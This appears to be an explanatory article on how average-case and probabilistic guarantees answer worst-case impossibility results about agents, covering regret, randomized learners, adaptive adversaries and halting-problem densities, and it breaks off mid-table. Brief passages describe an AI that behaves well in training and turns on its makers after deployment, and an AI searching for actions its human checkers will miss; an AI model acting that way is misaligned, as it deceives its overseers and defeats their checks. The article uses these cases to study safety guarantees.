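# Answering worst-case impossibility results about agents with average-case or probabilistic guarantees

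## Impossibility results about agents and the weaker guarantees offered in reply

An impossibility result is a proof that no agent or procedure of a given kind can meet a given standard in every case of a given class. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop (the halting problem). Löb's theorem similarly limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) counted over a hundred such results about computers that work together. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) collects results relevant to AI safety, many of them from mathematics, physics and economics.

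Impossibility proofs seldom make people give up. Lynch observed that most systems developers keep trying after someone has proved their task impossible, and attributed this more to flexible goals than to obstinacy. A developer who cannot have an absolute guarantee may settle for a system that works with "sufficiently high probability". *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) finds the same pattern after Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for merging voters' rankings satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. Researchers changed the conditions or the goal, and few concluded that fair procedures were hopeless. By contrast, *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that controlling advanced AI requires solving sub-problems that are provably unsolvable, so a solution would mean that several established results are wrong. This follows only if control requires solving those sub-problems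 in every case. If solving them in nearly every case is enough, the theorems don't settle whether control is possible.

Researchers therefore often respond to an impossibility result by accepting the theorem and proving that the standard holds on average, with high probability or in the long run, rather than in every case. This only sometimes resolves the worry that made the theorem interesting.

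### Agents, environments and regret

Most of the theorems use a set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An agent chooses actions, and an environment responds to them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe someone playing a video game, where the player sends only button presses and receives only pixels. They argue that real agents are never so cleanly separate from their world, which is a reason to apply theorems of this type with some care. In the formal version in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

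A policy π assigns an action to every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. The theorems depend only on an agent's behaviour, so "agent" and "policy" are often interchangeable, as in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). An environment μ determines the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. If chance plays a part, as in *Exploration Potential* (2016), μ instead gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.

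The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that π collects in μ, with later rewards counting for less and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With chance involved, it is the expected total. Let V*(μ) be the value of the best policy for μ in some comparison class, here the class of all policies. Regret is the shortfall:

R(π, μ) = V*(μ) − V(π, μ)

Regret is zero if no policy could have done better, and 1 if the agent got no reward where it could have got the maximum. Low regret is hard to achieve because the agent has to find out which environment it is in, while the best policy for μ is already fitted to μ.

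### For every agent there is a case on which it fails

An impossibility result has this form: for every policy π in a class of agents, there is an environment μ in a class of cases such that R(π, μ) exceeds some tolerance ε. Lattimore and Hutter's paper contains perhaps the cleanest example. For any computable policy π with two actions available, up and down, there is an environment that runs π's own program on the history so far and returns a reward of 0 if the agent does what π would do and 1 otherwise. An agent following π never receives any reward, while a policy that always did the opposite would receive the maximum at every step, so π's regret stays at 1.

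A result stated "for every agent" may cover fewer agents than it seems to. The proof covers only computable policies, because the environment in the example has to compute π's choice in order to punish it. Lattimore and Hutter construct an incomputable policy that does well on average in the long run, for some ways of discounting the future, and they note that their proof does not rule out a computable policy that uses randomness. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that becomes optimal with probability 1 in every computable probabilistic environment, provided the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead.

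Under the theorem, every agent fails in some environment, but which environment depends on the agent. The environment built to defeat π is easy for the policy that does the reverse, so the theorem does not supply a single environment that defeats every agent. It also does not show whether bad environments are rare or common, because the proof needs only one per agent.

Whether an agent fails depends on the standard, and a badly chosen standard can make a result trivial. Lynch gives the example of a system that must grant a shared resource to every computer that requests it. The task is trivially impossible if the computers don't have to return the resource, since one of them could keep it forever, and trivially possible if the system may prevent computers from making requests.

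Most of the negative proofs share a mechanism. Lattimore and Hutter start from an environment in which π does well, then construct another that looks the same to π as long as π behaves as it does, but in which some course of action that π never tries would have earned more reward. Lynch found that a hundred impossibility proofs in distributed computing all rest on nearly the same idea, that if a process sees the same thing in two situations, it does the same thing in both. The agent fails because it doesn't know which case it is in. An assumption about which cases are likely supplies some of that missing information, which is why it can recover much of what the worst case rules out.

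*No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) treats any impossibility theorem as a contradiction between a goal and a package of assumptions, mathematical structures and background beliefs. Researchers may resolve the contradiction by giving up any element, including one that nobody had noticed. For example, in 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that two families of symmetry in particle physics combine only trivially, and research on combining them largely stopped. Within a few years, three groups had combined them by using a more general kind of algebra than Coleman and Mandula had tacitly assumed.

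One way to answer an impossibility theorem about agents is to keep the worst-case standard but restrict the class of cases. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) points out that the resulting algorithm works only if one knows that the extra conditions hold. The other way, which every average-case reply takes, is to weaken the goal. This can work because, as Dardashti explains, a proof that rules out a goal does not rule out a weaker goal that the first one implies.

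### Four kinds of guarantee

The symbols are those above, with M for the class of environments.

| Guarantee | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | R(π, μ) ≤ ε for every μ in M | Regret up to ε, anywhere |
| Average-case | E[R(π, μ)] ≤ ε, with μ drawn from a stated distribution D | Total failure on cases that are rare under D |
| High-probability | Pr[R(π, μ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, with the source of the probability named | Any failure at all, with probability up to δ |
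| Asymptotic | (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n → 0 as n grows, for every μ in M | Any failure at all during any finite time |

In the last row, Rₜ is the agent's regret from time t onwards, given what has happened so far. A stricter asymptotic guarantee requires Rₜ itself to go to zero. The averaged version allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

A worst-case guarantee implies the average-case one for any distribution D. The converse is false, since an average regret of 0.00001 is compatible with complete failure in one case out of 100,000. Average-case and high-probability guarantees can be converted into each other with some loss. For example, if average regret is at most 0.00001, then by Markov's inequality regret reaches 0.01 in at most one case in a thousand. Some guarantees combine the worst case with an average. In smoothed analysis, described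 in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020), an adversary picks any input, random noise then changes it slightly, and the guarantee bounds the expected result for the adversary's best choice.

### A million plans

Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 possible plans, and 10 of them are disastrous. No worst-case guarantee of safety is possible, because the agent could pick one of the ten. If it picks a plan at random, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000. This is a high-probability guarantee, and the probability comes from the random pick. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and any other outcome as 0, the expected loss is 0.00001, which is an average-case guarantee. An asymptotic guarantee is also possible if the disasters are survivable. An agent that picks at random every day and never repeats a disastrous plan suffers at most ten disasters, so the share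 of disastrous days falls toward zero.

Suppose the agent instead searches through all the plans, scores each on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers really want, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The scores are sensible for almost every plan, but one of the ten disastrous plans happens to score highest. The agent therefore picks that plan every time, even though a random pick would be disastrous only 1 time in 100,000.

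The random pick stands for the base distribution, the one under which someone proved or measured the weaker guarantee. Optimization pressure is how strongly a selection process favours some cases beyond their frequency in the base distribution. Scott Garrabrant's 2018 essay *Optimization Amplifies* gives the example of drawing a million numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number picked at random from the list has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. The largest number almost certainly exceeds 4, because a list of a million should contain about thirty such numbers. Garrabrant stresses that optimization of any kind makes small probabilities an unreliable guide, even when, as here, nothing hostile is involved.

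Adversarial selection is the special case in which the selection process gains from the agent's failure. Buck Shlegeris's 2021 essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes this from a large space that merely contains some bad items. When a training process has no stake in the outcome, the risk depends on how often it would produce an unsafe system. But if an AI system is itself searching for actions that its human checkers will miss, the rarity of those actions offers little protection. Shlegeris therefore rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small fraction of possible actions are devastating.

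### Genuine escape and change of subject

A weaker guarantee is a genuine escape from an impossibility result if it still serves the purpose for which people wanted the stronger one, and a change of subject if it is true but no longer serves that purpose. The same theorem can be either. Suppose the owner of the million plans draws one at random each year and wants to know whether to insure against disaster. The owner needs to know that the chance of drawing a bad plan is 1 in 100,000, and the existence of ten bad plans doesn't make that figure less useful. If a developer wants to know whether to release the searching agent, the figure is still correct but irrelevant to the decision.

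An example from physics is the 1989 result of Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, who described measurements on three entangled particles whose results no theory with purely local causes can reproduce. Many physicists regard it as more powerful than John Bell's earlier theorem. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, points out that an ordinary classical machine can reproduce the same measurement results if one of its parts may send another a single bit. Such a hidden signal is not a plausible account of nature, but it is acceptable in a device that only has to output the right numbers. Cuffaro concludes that a theorem rules something out only relative to the question it is supposed to inform.

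Philosophers who redesign concepts use a similar test. For Brun (2016), the new concept has to resemble the old one and be useful for a given purpose. A weaker guarantee nearly always resembles the original, so the main thing to check is whether it is useful, which is impossible if nobody has stated the purpose. Dardashti traces some of the confusion over impossibility results in physics to goals that were not made explicit. Whoever judges a reply should therefore write down what the original guarantee was for before reading the reply, because afterwards it is too easy to find a purpose that fits the proof.

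There is a good case for weakening worst-case standards. If every candidate fails a standard, it can't help anyone choose among them. Roughgarden gives the example of a computer that keeps k pages of data in fast memory and must decide which to discard when it needs another. Every deterministic rule has some sequence of requests on which it misses every time, while a rule that knew the future requests would miss at most once in k. All the deterministic rules therefore tie, including the one that usually does best in practice, which is to discard the least recently used page. Other standards can be met only by agents that nobody wants, such as one that avoids disastrous plans by never carrying out any plan. Garrabrant, who wants more mathematical rigour in AI safety, still calls certainty that a system is safe "an impossibly high standard".

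The argument against relying on these weaker guarantees is that safety worries are often about selected cases. Roughgarden thinks it rather paranoid to assume that inputs are chosen to defeat an algorithm, except in security applications, but also warns that designing for an assumed distribution can produce brittle algorithms. Demski and Garrabrant describe a system that behaves well throughout training and turns against its makers after deployment. This is a single error, "carefully placed to do the most damage", and a low average loss does not rule it out. Shlegeris adds a point familiar from cryptography, that a scheme that is private when someone reads every message is also private when hardly anyone does, but the reverse does not follow.

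With the purpose on paper, six checks decide which case applies to a particular reply:

1. Find what the probability is taken over.
2. Check that the typical case is the one that matters.
3. Ask who or what selects the case.
4. Calculate how much selection the guarantee survives.
5. Check whether mistakes can be undone.
6. Put the weaker guarantee to its intended use.

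## Step one: find what the probability is taken over

The statement "this agent fails with probability at most one in a million" is incomplete because it leaves out what is random. The agent may choose its actions at random, the case may come from a distribution, or both. The first step is therefore to write out the impossibility result and the reply in full, with each "for every" and "there is" in order, and to mark where the probability comes among them.

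### Three places for the probability

Let c be the outcome of all the agent's coin tosses, x the case it faces, and F(c, x) the statement that the agent fails.

| Guarantee | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| For-each | For every x: Pr over c [F(c, x)] ≤ δ | In any given case, few coin outcomes cause failure |
| Random-case | Pr over x drawn from D [F(c, x)] ≤ δ | Few cases cause failure, counted by their frequency under D |
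| For-all | Pr over c [there is an x with F(c, x)] ≤ δ | Few coin outcomes leave any failing case at all |

The terms "for each" and "for all" come from compressed sensing, the reconstruction of signals from few measurements. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) uses them in this sense.

Suppose an agent locks a door with a code between 1 and 1,000,000. A case is a single guess by an intruder, and the agent fails if the guess is right. If the agent draws the code at random, it has a for-each guarantee with a δ of one in a million. It has no for-all guarantee, because some guess opens the door whatever the code is. If the agent always uses the code 7 and the guesses are random, it has a random-case guarantee with the same δ, but no for-each guarantee, because the guess 7 always opens the door. An author who doesn't specify what the probability is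 taken over could describe both agents as failing one time in a million.

A randomized agent is in effect a random draw from a set of deterministic agents. If a theorem shows that every deterministic agent in the set has a failing case, then the randomized agent has a failing case however its coins land, and a for-all guarantee is impossible. A reply that keeps "every case" and adds coins can therefore offer at most a for-each guarantee, and anyone who knows how the coins landed can in principle find a case that defeats the agent. How much the reply is worth depends on when the adversary (whoever or whatever picks the case) sees the coins.

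| When the adversary fixes the case | For-each | Random-case | For-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | Protects | Does not protect | Protects |
| During the tosses, knowing the earlier ones | Protects only if the proof allows for it | Does not protect | Protects |
| After all the tosses, knowing them | Does not protect | Does not protect | Protects |

*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) calls an adversary "oblivious" if they fix everything beforehand and "adaptive" if they react to the agent's earlier moves. The random-case column is the same in every row because an adversary has no reason to draw from D. Step two covers whether D describes anything that matters.

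With finitely many cases, a for-each guarantee can sometimes be turned into a for-all one. If each of n cases fails with probability at most δ, the chance that any of them fails is at most nδ. For the door, this bound is a million times one in a million, which is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is more useful when making δ small takes few extra resources. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes algorithms whose memory grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. To cover a million cases with a total failure probability of 1 in 1,000, such an algorithm must lower δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion, which roughly triples its memory.

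In other problems, a for-all guarantee is less accurate. Hardt and Woodruff compare the best error bounds for reconstructing a long list of numbers from few measurements. Suppose a list has one entry of 100 and 9,999 entries of plus or minus 1, and the tolerance is 10%. The for-each bound allows a total error (the square root of the summed squares) of about 110, while the for-all bound allows about 1,000. An answer of all zeros has an error of about 141, so it violates the for-each bound but satisfies the for-all bound, even though it misses the one large entry.

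### Calibrated forecasts for any weather

A forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%, and likewise for every other figure. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster, who starts with a prior probability distribution over weather sequences and updates it consistently, is calibrated with probability one. That probability is calculated from the forecaster's own prior, so the theorem is a random-case guarantee with the prior as D. It doesn't cover weather that the forecaster considers impossible.

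*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no prior does better. For any forecaster, suppose the true chance of rain depends on the forecast p. The chance is p + 1/2 if p is at most 1/2, and 1 − p if p is higher. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%. No forecast equals the resulting frequency. In the same year, Dawid gave an example that doesn't involve chance, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Both examples depend on computing the next forecast from the forecaster's method and the past weather, much as the environment in Lattimore and Hutter's example runs the agent's own program.

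In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game in which one side picks the whole weather sequence at the start and the other picks a forecasting method. The forecaster can win, but only by randomizing. The result is a for-each guarantee, meaning that for every weather sequence, the forecaster's random draws produce calibrated forecasts with probability approaching one.

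Dawid's example shows why randomizing the forecast helps. In the example, the weather depends on which side of 1/2 the forecast falls. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasting 49% and 51%. If the weather cannot depend on the toss, it rains about as often on the 49% days as on the 51% days, so one group can no longer be all rain and the other all dry. If this common frequency drifts away from 1/2, the forecaster moves both forecasts towards the new frequency.

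Whether randomizing forecasts helps depends on the order of moves. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* points out in a note that randomizing makes no difference if whoever chooses the weather can respond to the probability announced that day. Forecasts don't affect rain, but a published forecast of a bank run can set off or prevent the run, because depositors read it. According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), the randomized approach also requires ever finer forecasts, and a version of Oakes's example returns at any fixed precision.

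A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also meet this guarantee. This is useful if someone only needs stated probabilities to match frequencies, but anyone who wanted calibration as evidence of expertise has a reason to look for another test.

### Two experts and 10,000 rounds

The second reply concerns a predictor who guesses 0 or 1 in each of T = 10,000 rounds and learns the right answer after each guess. The comparison class contains two "experts", one who always says 0 and one who always says 1. Regret is the number of mistakes the predictor makes minus the number the better expert makes.

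*Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) gives the impossibility argument, which goes back to Thomas Cover. The adversary always makes the opposite of the prediction correct, so the predictor is wrong in all 10,000 rounds. One of the two constant answers is right at least half the time, so the better expert makes at most 5,000 mistakes, and regret is at least 5,000. If the predictor is deterministic, the adversary can write down all the answers in advance. Regret can be higher with more experts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that a deterministic algorithm choosing among K experts can lose in all T rounds while the best expert loses in at most T/K of them, which for ten experts means a regret of at least 9,000.

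The Hedge algorithm avoids this by randomizing. It gives each of N experts a weight of 1 and, after every round, multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small learning rate. It then predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by experts who predict 1. For N = 2 experts and T = 10,000 rounds, the best η is √(8 ln N / T), about 0.024, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 2.3%. When 1 has been right in 60 more rounds than 0, Hedge predicts 1 with a probability of about 0.80.

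The lecture notes *Online Learning* prove the bound by following the total weight, which starts at N:

1. In each round the logarithm of the total weight changes by at most −η times the probability of a mistake, plus η²/8.
2. The final total is at least the weight of the best expert alone, which is e^(−ηL*) if that expert made L* mistakes.
3. Putting the two together, the expected number of mistakes is at most L* + (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

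With the best η, the last two terms are about 29.4 each, and their sum is √(T ln N / 2), about 59, compared with the 5,000 a deterministic predictor can incur. If nobody knows T in advance, Hedge can restart over longer and longer periods, with a new η for each. According to the course notes *E1 245 Lecture 5* (2015), this multiplies the bound by about 3.4, to roughly 201.

Hedge predicts poorly against this adversary, making about 5,000 mistakes, because the adversary can always choose the answer to which Hedge assigns the lower probability. Its regret is small because the better expert does almost as badly. The reply is still fair because it uses the same comparison class as the impossibility result. A reply that also switched to an easier comparison class would need a separate defence.

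Hedge's weights depend on the past answers and not on its own past draws, so the bound on the summed probabilities of a mistake holds with certainty for every sequence of answers. The draws affect only whether the actual number of mistakes exceeds that sum. A standard inequality for such sums adds about 152 mistakes at the 99% level, so with 99% probability the actual regret is at most about 211. This bound holds even if the adversary knows the algorithm and every past draw, but, as Shalev-Shwartz stresses, the adversary must fix each answer without knowing the current round's draw. If it sees that draw first, the regret is 5,000 again.

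### Yao's minimax principle

Andrew Yao showed in 1977 how the worst case of randomized algorithms is related to the average case of deterministic ones. For finitely many deterministic agents a and cases x,

min over randomized agents A of max over x of E[cost(A, x)] = max over distributions D of min over a of E[cost(a, x)], with x drawn from D.

The left side is the best for-each guarantee a randomized agent can achieve, measured by expected cost. The right side is the average cost of the best deterministic agent when the cases come from the hardest distribution. The equality is an instance of John von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games, where one player chooses the agent and the other chooses the case.

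The principle shows which impossibility results randomization can get around. If a proof builds a separate bad case for each deterministic agent, a randomized agent might still do well on every input, but this is ruled out if the proof finds one distribution on which every deterministic agent does badly. *Online Span Minimization for Flexible Uniform Jobs* (2026) uses such a distribution, uniform over a few inputs, to show that any randomized algorithm for its scheduling problem must, on some input, have a span at least 4/3 of what is possible with perfect foresight.

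For the two experts, the hard distribution is a sequence of fair coin tosses. Over 10,000 rounds, any predictor then makes 5,000 mistakes on average, while the better of the two constant answers makes fewer by chance. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) derives the resulting regret as half the expected distance that a random walk travels in T steps, or about √(T/(2π)). This is about 40 for 10,000 rounds, so no randomised predictor can guarantee a regret below about 40. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) explains that an algorithm of Cover's comes within half a mistake of that figure. Hedge's 59 is not much higher.

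The same test applies to Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which chooses between up and down and always picks the unrewarded one. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step gets half the maximum reward on average in any environment that rewards exactly one of the two actions, so its regret falls from 1 to 1/2. No agent can guarantee lower regret, because if a fair coin decides at each step which action earns the reward, every agent gets half the maximum on average, while a policy fitted to the actual sequence gets all of it. Randomizing helps much more in the two-expert case because regret there is measured against two constant predictions instead of all policies.

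The principle, read from right to left, also gives a short proof of Foster and Vohra's result. The proof covers a long, fixed period and forecasts in whole percentages. For any known distribution over weather sequences, a deterministic forecaster can work out the chance of rain each day, round it and end up nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, there is therefore a single randomized forecaster who is nearly calibrated on every sequence.

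The principle offers no support to an average-case guarantee under a convenient distribution, because only the hardest D appears in it.

### Coins that the adversary sees too early

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) describes a computer with two pages of data and fast memory for only one of them. After each miss, the computer picks at random which page to keep. An oblivious adversary, who fixes the requests in advance, has only a 1/2ⁿ chance of making all n requests miss, or about one in a million for 20 requests. An adaptive adversary looks at which page is in memory and asks for the other, so every request is a miss. It only needs to see each random choice before making the next request, not predict it, because the choice can't cause a miss until then.

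This is how the cache differs from Hedge, whose draw for a round has no further effect once the adversary sees it. A reader of a randomized reply should therefore ask when each toss affects the result, and whether anything that influences the case can observe the toss before then.

Ben-David and colleagues generalized this point. Their strongest adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers, and at the end compares the algorithm's cost with the best possible cost for the whole sequence. Randomization does not help against this adversary, because if a randomized algorithm achieves some ratio to the best possible cost, a deterministic one achieves it too. The proof treats the requests and answers as a finite game in which both sides see every move, so one side must have a winning strategy. If the adversary had one, it would beat every deterministic algorithm and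 hence, on average, every random mixture of them, which contradicts the assumption that some randomized algorithm succeeds. The algorithm's side therefore has a winning strategy, which is a deterministic algorithm that achieves the ratio.

Roughgarden's example generalizes to a fast memory of K pages, for which the best deterministic ratio is K. A randomized algorithm achieves 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K against an oblivious adversary. With 100 pages, the ratios are 100 and about 5.2. Anyone who quotes the 5.2 is assuming that the requests don't depend on which pages the computer discarded. That assumption fails if, for example, a program adjusts its requests based on how quickly earlier ones were served.

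### Adversaries that react to past actions

Even if the current toss stays secret, the definition of regret is still a problem. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) observe in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that standard regret compares the player's loss with the loss from some other action in each round, while holding the player's actual history fixed. If the adversary reacts to that history, the comparison describes a situation that cannot occur, in which the adversary responds to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another.

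Standard regret then rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose that after one particular action the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every option in the next round. A player who repeats that action incurs this loss in almost every round but has almost no regret, since every alternative looks equally bad. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

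Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the player's loss with what the player would have lost by following the alternative from the beginning, with the adversary reacting to those choices instead. They prove that no player can keep policy regret small against every adaptive adversary. Suppose there are two actions and 10,000 rounds, and the adversary works out which action the player is more likely to choose first. If the player chooses it, the loss is 1 in every later round regardless of the action. Otherwise, the loss is 0 in every round. The player's expected loss is at least about 5,000, while always playing the other action would have led to no loss. Standard regret is always zero, because both actions have the same loss within any round. With ten actions, the adversary can impose these losses unless the player starts with the least likely action, which makes the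 expected loss at least about 9,000.

In this example, the coins stay secret, and the adversary needs to know only the player's initial probabilities. The player loses because the first move has permanent consequences, a problem which step five covers.

A positive result is still possible if the adversary's reactions depend only on the last m actions. The player divides the rounds into batches, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives the average loss to an ordinary learning algorithm as if the batch were a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary's reactions no longer depend on earlier batches, so the remaining losses are those the player would incur by always playing that action. For a player with k actions who sees only the chosen action's loss, Arora and colleagues bound policy regret by about (m + 1)(7k ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

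With two actions and a memory of one round, the bound is about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 20% of the maximum loss. Over ten million rounds, it falls to 2%. With a memory of ten rounds, the bound over 10,000 rounds exceeds the maximum loss, so it guarantees nothing. Sublinear policy regret against an adversary with bounded memory therefore answers the impossibility result only when the memory is short compared with the number of rounds. A reply that relies on it should give both the memory length and the number of rounds.

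### Learning the coins from the answers

In the examples so far, the adversary saw the coins directly or did not need them. It can also work them out from the agent's behaviour, as research on sketches has shown. A sketch is a short summary of a data set too large to store. The simplest one in Woodruff and Zhou's account estimates the sum of the squares of n numbers. It gives each position in the list a random sign, keeps a running total of the signed entries and squares it. For any fixed list, the estimate is correct on average over the signs, and averaging many such sketches makes it accurate with high probability. This is a for-each guarantee. But if a list of 10,000 entries of plus or minus 1 matches the signs of one sketch, that sketch gives 100,000,000 instead of 10,000.

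Hardt and Woodruff proved that an adversary can find such failures without ever seeing the signs. Their theorem covers every linear sketch, meaning one that multiplies the data by a random matrix fixed at the start, unless the summary is nearly as large as the data. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The adversary submits random lists and keeps those that the sketch reports as long.
2. These lists are slightly more aligned than average with the directions that the matrix measures.
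3. Combining many of them yields one direction that lies almost entirely among the measured ones.
4. Repeating this reveals nearly all the measured directions, after which the adversary submits lists that are large only where the matrix barely measures anything.

The attack needs a number of queries that is only polynomial in the size of the summary. It works no matter how much computing power the sketch uses to produce its answers, and even if the sketch adds fresh randomness to them.

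Random sampling can fail even faster. Woodruff and Zhou describe an adversary who submits numbers between 0 and 1 to an algorithm that keeps each one with a fixed probability. The adversary always submits the midpoint of the current range, starting with 0.5, and moves to the upper half if the algorithm keeps the number and to the lower half if it doesn't. As a result, every number kept is smaller than every number discarded. If the algorithm keeps 100 numbers out of 10,000, they are the 100 smallest, and the median of the sample is about the 50th smallest number instead of the 5,000th. The attack needs numbers with thousands of digits, so rounding would weaken it. Woodruff and Zhou emphasize that data can depend on an algorithm's random choices without malice. For example, a recommendation system receives such data when users react to its recommendations.

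For some years researchers conjectured that no small summary could stay accurate under adaptive queries about data with both insertions and deletions. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) refuted this. A linear sketch draws all its randomness at the start, so the adversary has the whole run to learn it. The new algorithm starts fresh sketches along the way and uses the older ones sparingly, mainly to check estimates. A failed check gives the algorithm some information about the data that arrived before the fresh sketch began. The memory it needs grows only with powers of log n and of the required accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to a family of related statistics that includes the number of distinct items.

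It also matters whether the probability of failure is bounded at each time step or over all steps together. The formal definition in the insertion-deletion paper bounds it at each step separately. With δ at 1 in 1,000 and a million steps, this allows a thousand wrong answers on average. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines δ as a bound on the probability that at least one step fails, so the same δ gives at least a 99.9% chance of no wrong answers. The main theorems of both papers give this stronger guarantee, but a reader who checked only the per-step definition would not know that.

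The later paper, whose results have computer-checked proofs, also puts a price on protection against adaptive questions. An analyst asks k questions about a population, each possibly prompted by earlier answers, and wants every answer to be within α of the truth. For 10,000 questions and an accuracy of 0.01, leaving out logarithmic factors, the required sample sizes are:

| Method | Sample size |
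|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | 10,000 |
| Fresh sample for every adaptive question | 100,000,000 |
| Earlier method, which adds noise to the answers | 1,000,000 |
| New method | 20,000 |

The new figure nearly matches a known lower bound, so in this problem the figure for a guarantee against an adversary who moves during the tosses is about twice that for a guarantee against one who moves before them.

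Fresh coin tosses help only while they stay hidden from the adversary. Woodruff and Zhou also consider a "white-box" adversary, who can read the algorithm's memory and all its random bits so far. In general, no small summary can then estimate the length of a list, although cryptography makes some weaker guarantees possible if the adversary's computing power is limited. If an agent takes its random numbers from a stored seed, and its environment contains a copy of both the program and the seed, the environment can compute every future toss as well. The agent is then effectively deterministic, and the original impossibility result applies.

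## Step two: check that the typical case is the one that matters

A random-case guarantee is only as relevant as D, the distribution the cases come from. The second step is to describe a typical case under D in plain words, then ask whether the person who wanted the original guarantee will ever meet one. For example, researchers have proved that an algorithm can solve the halting problem for almost all programs under one way of counting programs, and that no algorithm can under another.

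### Almost every program falls off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider programs for a simple Turing machine. A head moves along a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the tape has a left end, where the head starts, but no right end. The machine has n states plus a separate halt state. A program is a table with 2n entries, one for each combination of state and symbol, and each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Every entry has 4(n + 1) possible values, so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs with n states. A set of programs has asymptotic probability one if its share of all n-state programs tends to 1 as n grows. (The limit here concerns the size of the program, not the running time.)

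Hamkins and Miasnikov first count the programs that never halt because their tables don't contain the halt state. A random entry avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so all 2n entries avoid it with probability (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows.

The main proof raises this to 100%:

1. As long as a program keeps entering new states, each step uses a table entry that no earlier step has used. In a random table, that entry is equally likely to move the head left or right.
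2. Programs with many states rarely repeat one early on. With a million states, the chance of halting or returning to an earlier state within 100 steps is about 0.5%.
3. Until then, the head follows a random walk. By a 1921 theorem of George Pólya's, a random walk that starts at the left end eventually steps off it with probability 1. The chance is 50% at the first step and about 92% within 100 steps.
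4. At least 91% of programs with a million states therefore fall off the tape within 100 steps. With more steps and enough states, the figure gets as close to 100% as desired.

The algorithm runs a program until it halts, falls off the tape or repeats a state, which takes at most n steps. Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count falling off the tape as halting, so the algorithm nearly always answers "never halts" because the program fell off. Other undecidable questions become easy in the same way. For example, almost every program gives an answer for only finitely many inputs, because it falls off the tape after reading the first few symbols.

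This guarantee would help someone who draws tables at random, but not someone who wants to check software before installing it, since any program worth installing doesn't crash by running off the left end of the tape. Among tables with a million states, only about one in 10^42 starts by running a particular five-state program, and the share shrinks as the number of states grows. Once a program has returned to an earlier state without crashing, the theorem no longer applies to it. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, add that the density of the easy set doesn't help in guessing whether such a program halts.

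Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that their proof depends on the type of machine, and they call this dependence unsatisfactory. If the tape is infinite in both directions, the head cannot fall off, and they can decide only the 13.5% of programs from the warm-up. If the head moves on an infinite two-dimensional grid, the proof works again if one cell is broken and stops any computation that reaches it. They also warn that if a file with syntax errors counts as a program that does nothing, almost every C++ program is trivial.

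Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this "an anomaly stealing the result". One example is SpaciousC++, an invented language in which a file runs as ordinary C++ if its first half consists of spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. Any C++ program can be written in SpaciousC++, but nearly all SpaciousC++ files halt immediately. The table compares several ways of counting.

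| What is counted | Typical case | Halting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tables for a one-way tape | The head falls off | Solvable for almost all |
| Tables for a two-way tape | Not known | The warm-up solves 13.5% |
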